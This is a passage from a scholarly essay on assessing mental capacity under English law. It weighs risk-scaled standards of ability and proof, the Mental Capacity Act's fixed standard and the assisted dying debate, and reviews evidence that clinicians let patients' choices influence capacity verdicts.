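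Wilks doubted that the two versions differ in practice, and after a ten-minute conversation on a ward they may not. An assessor who feels uneasy about a refusal can say either that the patient needs more ability or that the patient has not yet shown enough. The versions differ when the assessor has plenty of evidence, because it can reassure a doctor who wants more proof but cannot help a patient who lacks the greater ability required.

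In their later defence of the risk-scaled standard, *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, Kim and Berens (2023) use a figure to compare the mistakes each approach produces. A fixed threshold sits in the middle of a zone of uncertainty, while a variable one moves down for low-risk decisions and up for high-risk ones. Since low-risk decisions are much more common, the fixed threshold leads assessors to wrongly find more people incompetent overall, and the variable threshold leads them to wrongly find more people competent. This is an advantage of scaling, because most of its mistakes leave people free to make small choices. For high-risk decisions, though, the variable threshold wrongly takes away more choices than the fixed one.

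### How much proof

The case for varying the proof can be put in a short derivation. An assessor must either let a choice stand or override it. Let *p* be the probability that the person lacks the ability to decide. Let *H* be the harm of letting an incapable person's choice stand, and *A* the wrong of overriding a capable person's choice. If the assessor lets the choice stand, the expected cost is *pH*, because the harm arises only if the person is incapable. If the assessor overrides it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*A*. Overriding costs less when

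*pH* > (1 − *p*)*A*

Adding *pA* to both sides gives *p*(*A* + *H*) > *A*, so the assessor should override when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *H*)

If *A* and *H* are both 10, the threshold is 0.5, and the assessor should override only people who are more likely than not to be incapable. If *H* rises to 90, the threshold falls to 0.1. The person needs the same ability in both cases.

If an assessor thinks a patient is 20% likely to be incapable and *H* is 10, letting the choice stand has an expected loss of 2 and overriding it has an expected loss of 8. When *H* is 90, letting it stand has an expected loss of 18 and overriding it still has 8, so the assessor overrides a patient who is 80% likely to be capable. At the threshold of 0.1, nine capable people lose their choice for every incapable person protected. Someone who finds that ratio shocking probably thinks that *A* is larger than 10.

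That matters, because the result depends on holding *A* still while *H* grows. Drane, Buchanan and Brock all argued that, as risk rises, failing to protect an incompetent patient becomes a worse mistake than overruling a competent one. But the wrong of overriding usually grows too. Doctors who force a transfusion on a capable Jehovah's Witness do her a far greater wrong than doctors who choose her antibiotic for her. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two:

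| Wrong of overriding a capable person (*A*) | Harm of letting an incapable choice stand (*H*) | Override when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.1 |
| 90 | 90 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.9 |

The gravity of a decision therefore justifies a lower threshold for overriding a person's choice only if more is at stake on one side than on the other.

Somebody also has to set *H*. The chance that the woman of 80 will die without surgery is a medical prediction, and her surgeon is well placed to make it. But it takes a value judgement to say how bad it would be for her to die at home at 82 instead of living longer after months in hospital. If the surgeon puts *H* at 90, she loses her choice at any probability of incapacity above 10%. By her own values *H* might be 10, in which case she keeps the choice unless she is more likely than not to be incapable. The evidence about her mind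 is the same in both cases. The surgeon's opinion of her refusal has lowered the threshold, so the proof version also lets the outcome affect the assessment. The legal scholar Elyn Saks raised this objection to sliding scales in 1991, when she asked "who is to define harm?"

Her question applies even if the assessor can judge how the person weighs the decision without judging the choice, because the assessor's values still enter when they compare the result with the threshold. The choice can also count twice, first as evidence of incapacity and again in setting the threshold. In the earlier example, among 100 patients with early dementia, refusing surgery raised the probability of incapacity from 10% to 36%. With a threshold of 10%, the refusal alone would be enough to override every patient who refused, which would breach the unwise-decision rule.

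The assessor could instead estimate *H* using the patient's own values. This would protect the woman of 80 and the Jehovah's Witness, but the values of someone with severe anorexia may themselves be in doubt. Writers' views of harm seem to affect whether they think riskier choices should require more ability. Berens and Kim found support for this requirement in 12 of the 15 publications that relied mainly on an objective or shared idea of well-being, but in only 2 of the 6 that relied mainly on the patient's own idea.

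The derivation leaves out the option of finding out more. Suppose that *p* is 0.36 and that *A* and *H* are both 10. Letting the choice stand has the lower expected loss, 3.6, and an assessment that settled the question beyond doubt would avoid all of it. If *A* and *H* are both 90, the threshold is the same, but the assessment would avoid an expected loss of 32.4. High stakes therefore justify a longer conversation, a second opinion or a return visit in the morning, even when they don't justify a different threshold, and this conclusion doesn't require deciding which option is worse.

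### The Act's fixed standard

Shipsides and colleagues argue that the Mental Capacity Act does not require more ability or more proof for riskier choices. In 1993 the Law Commission first seemed to accept Lord Donaldson's idea, but in a second consultation paper that year it had "some difficulty" with it. The Commissioners concluded that some decisions require a person to understand more information than others, but that a broad understanding of that information is always enough. They had more sympathy with varying the proof required, but rejected a standard above the balance of probabilities because they believed the ordinary civil standard already rose with the gravity of the consequences.

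Their version has the opposite effect from the one bioethicists defend, although Shipsides and colleagues do not dwell on the difference. In court, somebody has to prove incapacity, so a higher standard of proof would make it harder to override a grave choice, as in the bottom row of the table. Wicclair and others instead want more evidence before accepting that a person is competent. "Graver decisions need more proof" can therefore mean opposite things, depending on whether somebody has to prove capacity or incapacity.

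The House of Lords rejected both possibilities in Re B (2008), a case about taking a child into care. Lady Hale held that the standard of proof was the balance of probabilities, "neither more nor less", however serious the consequences. Lord Hoffmann added that there is only one civil standard. Section 2(4) of the Act uses that standard, and Court of Protection judges have followed Re B in capacity cases.

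In the derivation's terms, the Act fixes the threshold at 0.5 for every decision. A defender need not claim that the two wrongs are always equally bad, and can better argue that a fixed threshold gives judges one less way to let their opinion of the choice affect the ruling. The risk falls on people who are probably capable but may not be. If a judge thinks it 40% likely that a patient cannot weigh the information, the patient may refuse treatment and die.

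Risk still affects assessments under the Act, because a riskier option often has more consequences for the person to understand. Shipsides and colleagues compare two men with the same head injury who want to make a speculative investment. One would risk a tiny part of his savings and the other nearly all of them. The same standard applies to both, but the second man also has to understand what his future care might cost and how he would pay for it if he lost the money, so he may lack capacity even if the first man has it. This approach also treats accepting and refusing alike, because a patient must understand the consequences of both. Sir James Munby said in a 2021 High Court judgment that courts ask whether a person can make the decision, without examining separately the capacity to consent and the capacity to refuse.

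But danger and difficulty don't always go together. The man with the infected foot needs to understand little more than that he may die without surgery, while choosing between two pensions can be very confusing but fairly safe. Wicclair thought that complexity explained why people want a higher standard for risky choices. Seven of the publications Berens and Kim reviewed deny that complexity can fully explain this. Someone who thinks that danger alone should raise the standard will find the Act too lenient about simple but fatal refusals.

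Shipsides and colleagues add that assessors should spend more time and effort when the risk is high, and they cite two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in support. In Arskaya v Ukraine (2013), a patient with symptoms of mental disorder repeatedly refused life-saving treatment, and his doctors accepted the refusals without questioning his capacity. The court found a breach of the right to life. In Traskunova v Russia (2022), a mentally ill woman became more unwell during one clinical trial and died after joining a second. The court criticised her doctors for accepting her consent without properly assessing her. Because she had consented, a scheme that examined only refusals would not have prompted an assessment.

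The view that riskier choices need more proof may still hold outside court, where people make most decisions about capacity and need only a reasonable belief that the person lacks it. Shipsides and colleagues think the grounds for this belief can be fairly slight in an emergency if treatment would save the person's life. So a paramedic who treats a drowsy man despite his protests may be acting lawfully on evidence that would not satisfy a judge.

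### Assisted dying

Assisted dying may be the strongest case for thinking the Act's standard is too lenient about dangerous choices. The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have allowed adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live to seek help to end their lives, subject to approval by two doctors and an expert panel. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy, the Bill referred directly to the Mental Capacity Act. Other countries with assisted dying laws also require capacity. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review, describes a fairly consistent view across legal systems that graver interventions call for stricter conditions, but the English test contains no such rule.

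The Bill is not law. The House of Commons passed a first version in 2025, but it ran out of time in the House of Lords in April 2026 (Bell, *Assisted dying bill heading back to Parliament*). Lauren Edwards, a Labour MP, reintroduced it in June, and MPs rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September. Less than three months later, more than 50 Labour MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to make time for another vote (Mansfield, *Welsh Labour MPs back fresh push for assisted dying law*). Downing Street answered that any change was for Parliament to decide. The Isle of Man makes its own laws, and its assisted dying law received Royal Assent on 16 October, but nobody can use it until April 2028 at the earliest (Christian Today, *Isle of Man assisted suicide bill receives Royal Assent*).

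Supporters of a stricter test can point out that the Act's principles protect patients from doctors who want to treat them. The presumption of capacity, the unwise-decision rule and the burden of proof all favour letting the person's choice stand. When someone asks for help to die, the same principles favour an irreversible, lethal act. A doctor who thought it 40% likely that depression had left an applicant unable to weigh the decision would still have to treat her as capable. The duty to help people decide also seems strange here, since staff would have to help a person with a learning disability become able to choose death. The Royal College of Psychiatrists was among the bodies that raised concerns about the Bill.

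Supporters of the Act's test can answer that it already applies to choices that end in death. C refused dialysis under it and died within weeks. They may ask why a dying man who wants to choose when he dies should have to meet a higher test than she did.

One reply is that overriding a refusal of treatment wrongs a person in a different way from denying a request for an assisted death. To override C, doctors would have had to attach her to a machine against her will three times a week, but they can deny an assisted death without touching anyone. *A* is then smaller and the threshold lower, though leaving someone to a death they dread is also a serious wrong. The harm of a mistake may also be smaller, because C might have lived for decades and the dying man has months. But this argument values a dying person's remaining life less, and the fixed standard keeps assessors from making that kind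 of judgment.

Parliament could avoid leaving these prices to each assessor. It could keep the Act's four abilities and require doctors to be satisfied, to a stated high standard, that every applicant has them. The bar for proof would then be the same for everyone who applied, and no doctor could raise it for an applicant whose reasons seemed poor. The doctor would still have to judge the applicant's weighing, with all the difficulties that involves. (A later section discusses proposals to give AI systems a part in that judgement.)

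## How assessors come to judge the choice

Judges decide only a few disputes about capacity, and clinicians and social workers carry out nearly all other assessments. They decide whom to assess, what to ask, how much a danger matters and what to record, and the patient's choice can influence each decision. Professionals who mean to use a process test can therefore end up using an outcome test.

An experiment would be the best way to find out how often this happens. Researchers could give each assessor one of two versions of an interview that differ only in whether the patient accepts or rejects the advice, then compare the verdicts. Baron and Hershey studied the effect of results in a similar way. But the research on working assessors consists mostly of observation, interviews and surveys. These can show that findings of incapacity are more common when the choice is unwelcome, or that assessors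 admit to judging the choice, but they can rarely show that the choice changed the verdict.

### Whom staff assess

Poole, Bond and colleagues (2014), in *Going home?*, studied how hospital staff in the north-east of England decide whether people with dementia can go home. A doctor training in geriatric medicine told one of their focus groups that if the team and the relatives think a patient needs care, and the patient doesn't object, staff do not routinely assess capacity: "We only assess their capacity if they don't [agree]." A psychiatric nurse who advised the wards thought staff should assess every patient, instead of waiting until staff wanted to make a decision the patient would dislike.

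Physicians in Switzerland reported a wider range of prompts for questioning capacity. For *Medical decision-making capacity* (2014), Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 3,500 senior physicians and analysed 763 replies. They asked how often certain kinds of behaviour would make a physician wonder about a patient's capacity. The table gives the share who answered "in most cases" or "always".

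| What the patient does | Physicians alerted |
|---|---|
| Makes a decision that the physician finds incomprehensible | 81.5% |
| Consents at once, in desperation, to every treatment proposed | 64.0% |
| Says that they do not care about the decision | 63.3% |
| Disagrees with the physician's recommendation | 43.3% |

According to these answers, disagreement alone alerts fewer physicians than desperate consent does, which is how a process test should work. But the most common of the four prompts depends partly on how well the physician can imagine other people's reasons. Fewer than one in four physicians replied, and those who did were probably more interested in capacity than their colleagues. They were also describing what they would do, and may be less even-handed on a busy ward.

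The claim that staff question capacity mainly when patients refuse treatment rests on what clinicians say about their own practice, not on a count. According to *Liaison psychiatry for older adults in the general hospital*, wards asked one psychiatric service for advice on capacity in 8.5% of referrals, on diagnosis in 82.5% and on management in 90.5%. *Navigating the landscape of legal medicine* (2025) covers about 300 consultations on consent and capacity over four years at an Italian hospital. Orthopaedic wards requested 40% of them, and a third concerned a broken thigh bone. Of 291 patients, 70 (24%) had the capacity to consent, and in 75% of cases staff went ahead without consent because they considered the treatment urgent and necessary. None of these figures separates patients who refused treatment from those who were too confused to say anything. Brown and colleagues ended a 2013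 study, *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, by asking whether doctors are more likely to assess patients who refuse, but the study's design could not answer this.

Several psychiatrists interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* said that colleagues asked them to assess capacity when the pressing need was to help someone in a crisis, or to find out whether the team could overrule the patient. Their examples included patients with borderline personality disorder who came to hospital after an overdose and then refused emergency care. One psychiatrist concluded that such a patient wanted to be looked after, because she had alerted the services herself and had not resisted getting into the ambulance. These patients needed help that a verdict on capacity would not have given, and the psychiatrists responded by listening to them and acknowledging their distress.

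Assessing only people who refuse treatment does not breach the unwise-decision rule, but it affects who loses the right to decide. Raymont and colleagues (2004) interviewed 159 medical inpatients with the MacArthur tool and judged that 50 of them (31%) lacked capacity, so staff who assess only refusers could miss many patients who lack it. Even if every assessment were correct, staff would overrule only people who had disagreed with them.

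### People with dementia who wanted to go home

Poole and colleagues also collected the most detailed evidence on the verdicts themselves. Marie Poole observed three wards in two hospital trusts over nine months in 2008 and 2009. The team followed 29 patients with dementia or a similar impairment whose return home was in doubt. They read the patients' records, held 92 interviews with patients, relatives and staff, and followed up some patients three months after discharge.

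Staff judged that 13 of the 29 had the capacity to decide where to live:

| Judgement by staff | Went home | Went into a care home | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had capacity | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Lacked capacity | 1 | 14 | 1 |

The verdict on capacity thus almost determined where a patient went. That alone doesn't show that staff based the verdict on the patient's choice, because severe dementia weakens a person's ability to decide and increases the care they need. Patients whom staff considered capable averaged 20 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short 30-point test of memory and orientation, and the others averaged 15. The figures also don't show which patients wanted to go home, so they don't allow a comparison between those who agreed with staff and those who didn't.

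Staff considered 20 of the 29 cases borderline, and these split evenly between findings of capacity and incapacity. Poole and colleagues argue that values matter most in such cases. From what they saw and heard, they concluded that teams were likely to decide that patients who disagreed with them lacked capacity, and that worries about risk influenced these decisions.

One of their examples is a 74-year-old man they call Mr Collier, who lived alone in a squalid home and wanted to go back to it. His average score on the memory test was 28, the highest in the study. His social worker said he had "quite a good façade" but could not understand what was safe. He had refused carers, and when staff suggested sheltered housing he always said he might consider it later. Staff decided he lacked capacity and sent him to a residential home on the other side of the city. Three months later he was still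 unhappy about it and felt the staff had "tricked" him.

Mr Collier's high score doesn't prove that staff were wrong. The test measures memory and attention, and someone can do well on it but be unable to use what they know. The social worker also said that he confabulated, meaning that he filled gaps in his memory with invented details, but her evidence was mostly that he had turned down what the team offered. Many people with good judgement put off a move, but the social worker took it as a symptom.

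The case of Mrs Friar comes closer to showing that the choice affected the verdict. Staff had heard that her home was "like a madhouse", and a junior doctor described her as "not all there". After someone visited the house, staff changed their view of her and her husband and decided that she had capacity, and she went home. Staff learned more from the visit about how dangerous her choice was than about how she had made it. But they could have learned about both, because if they had doubted her account of her life at home, the visit may have shown them that it was true.

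With Mrs Carter, a home visit had the opposite effect. She was 90 and said that nobody came in to help her, but her daughter said that someone came three times a day to give her medication and that her grandsons brought her meals. An occupational therapist watched her try to make a hot drink at home and saw that she couldn't work out how far to fill the kettle. The team treated the therapist's report as firm evidence about her capacity, although the task tested practical skills. Someone who can't make a hot drink may still be able to decide to live where other people will make it for her. Mrs Carter's belief that she had no help was better evidence, because she couldn't weigh the risks of going home without knowing how much she depended on other people.

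Some staff did accept findings of capacity that they disliked. A nurse who assessed patients' care needs described a woman who had "passed the capacity test" and gone on living in a way the nurse considered very unsafe. The nurse thought the assessor had spent too little time with the woman, but would not dispute that she had capacity. Relatives found it harder to separate capacity from safety. In a focus group of family carers, one defined capacity as the ability to make a safe decision.

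Mujic and colleagues' 2009 study of older hospital patients referred to a psychiatric service also found that patients who disagreed with the clinical team were more likely to be judged incapable. But incapacity could have caused the disagreement, since a patient who can't take in the risks of going home is more likely to insist on going. Poole and colleagues are better placed to say what staff were thinking, but they had to interpret what they observed. They stated that they favoured protecting the rights of people with dementia. Some of them also worked with the staff they studied and thought highly of them, which makes their criticism more credible. All but one of the patients were white British, and the fieldwork began less than a year after the Mental Capacity Act came fully into force. Their study strongly suggests that patients' choices affected verdicts, but it doesn't prove this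 for any one patient.

Charlotte Emmett, a law lecturer on the team, wrote in a guest post for a legal blog, *The significance of capacity assessments for care and residence decisions* (Emmett, 2012), that assessors can all too easily decide that someone who won't change their mind when told of the risks lacks "insight" and therefore lacks capacity. She compared such a patient to a sky-diver, who may know everything that can go wrong and jump anyway. She also noted that CC v KK, in 2012, was the first case in which anyone had challenged professionals' assessment of this kind of capacity in the Court of Protection. The judge held that all the professionals, including a psychiatrist with 21 years' experience, had taken the wrong approach.

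### What assessors make of "weighing"

In *Assessments of mental capacity*, Rogers and Bright (2019) report telephone interviews about how assessors judge capacity. They interviewed people who assess whether patients and care home residents can consent to their confinement, and people who check those assessments. The abstract gives a sample of 21, but they describe 16 interviews: eleven with best interests assessors, who are usually social workers, three with doctors who act as mental health assessors, and two with officials who sign off the assessments.

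Rogers and Bright sent each participant four short invented cases half an hour before the interview. They asked participants to judge whether the person in each case had capacity and to rate, from 1 to 10, how much various factors would influence that judgement. The risk of harm without 24-hour care scored 7 on average, slightly below case law at 7.5. One participant gave risk no weight, explaining, "The level of risk isn't relevant: it's about his appreciation of the risk."

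That participant had the law right, but the others' scores are hard to interpret. A careful process test also takes account of risk, so a high score doesn't show that an assessor was judging the choice. The interviews contain clearer evidence. One best interests assessor said that colleagues sometimes use "on balance of probability" to mean "it's risky, so I will go with the safest decision". Assessors who do this replace the Act's fixed standard of proof with one that falls as the danger rises.

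Two of the three doctors said that the judgement was subjective. One, speaking of weighing in particular, thought it could be straightforward in some cases of dementia or psychosis. But he thought that many people with personality disorders decide emotionally and change their minds from day to day, so the assessor has to judge what the pattern means. The other said that capacity assessments "sound like they are objective but they are completely subjective". Rogers and Bright conclude that the language of the Act makes value judgements look objective when they are not. Banner reached a similar conclusion by philosophical argument, and here people who assess capacity agree with her. The interviews show that some assessors believe their values affect the verdict, but they don't show that other values would have led to different verdicts.

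The participants disagreed about each of the four people in the cases, but they tended to think that three lacked capacity. Most thought the fourth, a young man with a learning disability and autism, probably had capacity, although according to the case notes his social worker had found that he lacked it. Many were reluctant to answer without meeting the person. Rogers and Bright suggest that assessors may expect incapacity because they are used to meeting people who lack it. If so, the way staff select people for assessment also affects the verdicts, because assessors who see mainly doubtful cases will begin by doubting the person's capacity.

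Few participants mentioned the requirement for an impairment of the mind or brain, and none mentioned that it must cause the inability to decide. Without that link, an assessor has little basis for telling a symptom from a preference. The participants were volunteers describing their own practice, and most came from one profession. They all read the same four cases, with the same choices, so the study could not have detected an effect of the choice on the verdict.

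### The assessor's own values

Hermann and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the choice. They presented physicians with a cancer patient whose capacity is in doubt. With chemotherapy he has a 70% chance that the tumour will stop growing and not return, and without it he will probably die within a few months. They asked the physicians whether they would apply a higher standard of mental ability if he accepted the treatment, if he refused it, or in neither case. About two-thirds (66.8%) would apply the same standard in both cases, and 31.7% would apply a higher one if he refused.

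For nearly a third of the physicians, then, the patient's choice changed the test he had to pass. This is better evidence than an association, because the patient and his illness stay the same and only his answer differs. But the physicians were predicting how they would judge an invented patient, and they reported the standard they would use rather than a verdict. Many may also have been following the risk-scaled standard on principle, as Buchanan and Brock recommended. Their answers were also inconsistent. Of those who said in answer to a general question that the severity of the consequences was "very relevant" to capacity, 58% later chose equal standards for the cancer patient.

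In the next question, the same patient has refused chemotherapy and asks for assisted suicide. Over a third of the physicians (36.2%) would set a higher standard for this request than for the refusal of treatment. 125 physicians (16.4%) said they would find the patient capable only if they were personally convinced that assisted suicide was his best option, which is an explicit outcome test. Some of these 125 may have been thinking about whether they could take part in his death, although the question was only about his capacity.

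Physicians also say their values matter, though they disagree about how much. *Value-impregnated factual claims may undermine medical decision-making* cites figures from Hermann and colleagues in which 26.1% of physicians said their own values influenced their judgements of capacity "rather much" or "very much", 51.5% said "rather little" and 22.4% said not at all. The article attributes the differences between physicians' judgements to their personal values, but a survey can only show that the two vary together. It also warns that people may answer differently when the question is less direct. Physicians who know they are supposed to be neutral have a reason to understate their values' influence, and they may not notice it.

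*Compulsory Interventions in Severe and Persistent Mental Illness* reports a survey of Swiss psychiatrists about patients whom two independent experts had found able to decide. Some psychiatrists still opposed the patient's decision or supported coercion. They may have doubted the experts because they disliked the choice, which would be outcome thinking. Or they may have accepted that the patient had capacity and been willing to override the choice, as Culver and Gert thought doctors sometimes should. The survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Only a third of the psychiatrists contacted replied, and all were German speakers.

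### Writing the reasons afterwards

An assessor is supposed to decide whether a person has capacity before anyone decides what is best for them. In early 2012, researchers from the Universities of Bristol and Bradford and the Mental Health Foundation reported on how professionals in England and Wales make best-interests decisions. Keeling's *Mental Capacity and the Right to Make Stupid Decisions* describes what the researchers called a "concertina effect", in which professionals made both decisions at once. The researchers suggested that professionals had often already settled on a course of action and needed a finding of incapacity to carry it out.

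According to Keeling, the same research found that professionals often seemed to assume that people with particular disabilities or histories lacked capacity when they made an apparently unwise decision. This combines a status test with an outcome test, and Keeling concluded that it leaves people with intellectual disabilities no room to make unwise decisions. The concertina effect would be the most direct evidence here that a person's choice determines the finding about their capacity, because a professional needs a finding of incapacity to impose a plan only if the person objects. But the effect is the researchers' interpretation of what happened, and Keeling gives no figures for how often it occurred.

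In Poole and colleagues' study, the nurse who wanted every patient assessed described the same habit, saying that staff start with the outcome they want for the patient and then work out how to get there. The researchers could not have found this in the written records, because staff had formally recorded an assessment for only 14 of the 29 patients, and the notes contained a final decision on capacity for about two-thirds of them.

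When staff did fill in a form, it could reveal very little. A consultant completed one for Mrs Gardiner, a woman of 79 who lived alone. The consultant described the decision as "To accept residential care" and wrote "Yes" beside the question of whether she could use and weigh the information. She had said that she was afraid to go home, and she was willing to stay in care. Nobody reading the form could tell whether the consultant had examined how she weighed her options or had just been satisfied that she agreed. In a separate entry, a psychiatric nurse wrote that Mrs Gardiner couldn't retain the information and so lacked capacity that day. Staff eventually decided that she had capacity, and she went home.

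In May 2013 the House of Lords appointed a select committee to ask whether the Act was working as Parliament had intended (Murphy, 2023, *Best interests decisions for people with advanced dementia*). Its 2014 report, as summarised by Rogers and Bright, praised the Act but found that professionals remained averse to risk and paternalistic. Evidence given to the committee suggested that fear of litigation, or of other consequences for themselves, influenced professionals more than the Code of Practice did. A 2016 review by Marshall and Sprung of 32 studies relevant to nursing reported similar findings. It also mentioned studies in which professionals let the outcome of a person's decision guide their assessment of capacity.

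The Lords committee drew on a wide range of witnesses, so its findings are good evidence that the problem was common. But testimony can't show how often an assessor would have reached a different verdict if the person had agreed. The explanation is also uncertain. Rogers and Bright's participants gave fear of litigation an average score of 3.5 out of 10, the lowest of any factor, and several said they could defend a well-reasoned assessment. They may have been unusually confident, or less willing to admit to fear than to concern for the person's safety.

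### How often assessors agree

If assessors' values affect their verdicts, assessors with different values should often disagree about the same person. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 when two assessors always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

Agreement between assessors varies widely across studies. In 1997 Marson and colleagues found only limited agreement among senior doctors with expertise in geriatrics about whether patients with mild Alzheimer's disease could consent to treatment. In another study, practising psychiatrists judged two invented cases, and their verdicts matched an expert's little better than chance (kappa 0.17 and 0.12), although nobody had independently checked the expert's verdict. In 2008, by contrast, Singhal and colleagues found high agreement between doctors' and nurses' assessments (kappa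 0.72). Experts often disagreed in the court cases that Ruck Keene and colleagues studied.

Assessors may disagree because the test leaves room for their values, but also because they ask different questions, see the person on different days or misunderstand the law. Agreement does not guarantee that they are applying a process test, either. A doctor and a nurse on the same ward may both worry about a frail man who wants to go home to a steep staircase, and both may find that he lacks capacity because of that worry. Shared worries like this could produce a perfect kappa even though the assessors were judging outcomes. To detect outcome thinking, researchers would have to compare agreement on patients who accept advice with agreement on patients who reject it, and test whether assessors lean towards finding capacity or incapacity in each group.

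### Remedies

More training is the most common recommendation, made by the Lords committee and most reviewers since. Rogers and Bright doubt that more teaching of legal detail will be enough. Nearly all their participants could already suggest sensible ways to help people in the four cases decide, such as bringing in someone who could sign or visiting more than once. They recommend that assessors also reflect on their own emotions and values, with regular supervision, but they did not test whether this changes verdicts.

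Researchers in Switzerland designed an assessment form that records the physician's intuitions and value judgements as well as the patient's abilities. According to *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia*, they then interviewed physicians to find out whether it was usable and practical. A reviewer could learn more from such a form than from the single word "Yes" on Mrs Gardiner's. The form depends on physicians recognising their own values, though, and more than a fifth of those in the Swiss survey thought theirs had no effect.

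Since 2006, a hospital in Edmonton, Canada, has tried to change the whole procedure by using a model that combines a set pathway for staff with worksheets, teaching and mentoring. In *Outcomes of a Decision-Making Capacity Assessment Model*, Charles, Kothavade and colleagues (2022) set out to measure how the model affected the need for formal capacity interviews. Needing fewer interviews would be a benefit if staff had settled the patient's problem some other way, such as by arranging enough help at home. But a count of interviews can't show whether staff judge the patient's choice in the interviews they still hold.

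Structured interviews, in which the assessor works through set topics, have the best evidence behind them but are still uncommon. Of the physicians in Hermann and colleagues' survey who carried out explicit assessments, 92.8% used unstructured interviews with their own questions, and only 7% used a standardised interview. In Cairns and colleagues (2005), two researchers guided by the MacArthur tool interviewed the same psychiatric inpatients one to seven days apart and reached almost perfect agreement. This agreement is impressive because the patients' condition could have changed between the interviews, but the interviewers were researchers who were not running a ward or responsible for what happened to the patients.

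A structured interview should reduce some of the ways the choice affects the verdict. An assessor who has to ask about each ability can't rely on a general impression that the patient is being unreasonable, and a patient who agrees has to answer the same questions as one who refuses. But a structured interview can't help patients whom staff never assess. It also doesn't settle how much weight a person must give to the danger of living alone, so two assessors who both think the danger should decide the matter could ask the same questions, agree with each other, and overrule the same people. Nobody seems to have tested whether structured interviews make verdicts depend less on the choice. Researchers could do so by giving assessors the two versions of one interview, with and without the structure.

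## When respect for unwise decisions becomes a reason not to assess

Some staff accept a person's choice without applying either the outcome test or the process test. For example, they meet a man who lives among rotting food and refuses help, remember that the law presumes capacity and protects unwise decisions, and leave without finding out why he refuses.

Neither the presumption of capacity nor the unwise-decision rule justifies skipping an assessment when there is reason to doubt a person's capacity. The presumption is not evidence that the person can decide, and the unwise-decision rule doesn't let staff infer capacity from a bad choice. People with capacity have a right to make unwise decisions, so staff who cite that right instead of assessing the person have assumed the capacity they needed to check.

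### Reviews after a death or serious harm

Most of the evidence about this failure comes from Safeguarding Adults Reviews, which local safeguarding boards in England hold under the Care Act 2014. According to Community Care, a news site for social workers, a board must arrange a review if an adult in its area has died from known or suspected abuse or neglect and there is concern that agencies could have protected them better. It must also arrange one if an adult has survived serious abuse or neglect, and it may review other cases involving people with care needs. Many reviews concern self-neglect, in which people endanger themselves by not looking after their health, hygiene or home.

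The Local Government Association's *Second national analysis of Safeguarding Adult Reviews* covers 652 reviews that boards completed between April 2019 and March 2023. They concern 861 people, 82% of whom had died. Self-neglect featured in 390 reviews (60%), up from 45% in the previous analysis. Researchers read 229 of the reviews in depth. In 58% of these, reviewers criticised how staff had dealt with mental capacity, which made it the second most common failing in direct work after the handling of risk (82%). Reviewers praised staff's attention to capacity in only 11%. In an earlier analysis of 27 London reviews, 21 mentioned capacity.

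*Second national analysis of safeguarding adult reviews*, by Preston-Shoot, Braye and colleagues, cites a reviewer who described an "erroneous belief" among staff that the unwise-decision rule amounts to a right to make unwise decisions. This left staff unsure whether they could intervene even when the risk was extreme. Other reviewers found that staff had attributed self-neglect, drug use, sex work or alcohol dependence to "lifestyle choice". In one review of four people, staff had recorded doubts about the capacity of three after an apparently unwise decision, but the reviewer found no evidence of an assessment.

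Some assessments were missing for reasons other than misreading the Act. A money management service left assessments to council social workers, even though the lack of one was hindering its own work. Elsewhere, staff relied on old assessments or lacked the confidence to carry out new ones. The 58% covers all these failings, as well as cases in which staff assumed that someone lacked capacity, so it does not show how often the unwise-decision rule was the cause. The researchers also deliberately included every review that featured certain rarer kinds of abuse, so the percentage may not hold for all 652 reviews.

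Preston-Shoot and colleagues describe another mistake, in which services "walked away" once staff had decided a person had capacity. Even a correct finding of capacity only means that staff can't override the refusal. They can still come back, offer something else or try to persuade the person, as MacDonald told the doctors of the woman who refused dialysis. The Care Act requires councils to assess some people's needs without their consent, including people at risk of abuse or neglect, and several reviewers found staff who didn't know this. In one review, community nurses responded well when a man who had fallen again refused to go to the emergency department. They explained the risk, confirmed he had capacity to refuse, and found him a bed in a community hospital instead.

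The case of a man known as Peter shows how hard self-neglect can be to assess. According to BBC News' *Council 'failed' in care of alcoholic man*, he had lifelong problems with alcohol, and his home in Somerset had no heating or hot water and was full of rubbish, rotting food and rats. He moved into a care home, where some of the same problems continued and he developed a disease of the blood vessels in his feet. He would agree to wound care, hospital admission and even amputation, then often change his mind. He died in hospital in January 2022. Somerset Council's *Somerset Safeguarding Adults Board review recommends improvements following death of Somerset resident* includes a recommendation that the board consider adding recent court judgments on capacity to its guidance on risk, in a form practitioners can use.

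Rosaria Candura also agreed to an amputation and withdrew her agreement more than once, and the Massachusetts Appeals Court refused to treat her changes of mind as incompetence. Peter may likewise have been frightened or ambivalent, or he may have meant what he said each time and been unable to act on it when the moment came. A single conversation could not have shown which, because he would have sounded sensible on a day when he agreed to treatment.

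### Passing the interview

Some people with frontal lobe damage can describe a sound plan and fail to carry it out. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reviews the literature on this condition, also known as the "knowing-doing dissociation". The best-known patient is EVR, an accountant who lost parts of both frontal lobes in an operation. Afterwards he could not do his job properly, and simple tasks took him hours. Yet his IQ was over 130, and he scored well even on tests meant to detect problems with planning and control.

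The usual explanation is that the assessor does part of the patient's thinking during an interview by choosing the subject, stating the risks and asking what the patient would do. At home, the patient has to notice that there is a decision to make, remember the relevant facts and resist their first impulse without help. Suppose a man with this kind of injury tells a social worker that he would never lend money to a stranger, and explains why. That evening a stranger knocks and he hands over £50. He understood the danger when the social worker raised it, but did not think of it at the door.

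Neuropsychologists writing for the British Psychological Society have seen the same pattern after strokes, infections and blows to the head, and in people with long-standing, poorly controlled diabetes or dementia that affects the frontal lobes. The Conversation's *Frontal lobe paradox* recommends testing people in situations that resemble everyday life, because a shopping trip can reveal difficulties in someone who has normal intelligence and scores normally on memory and attention tests.

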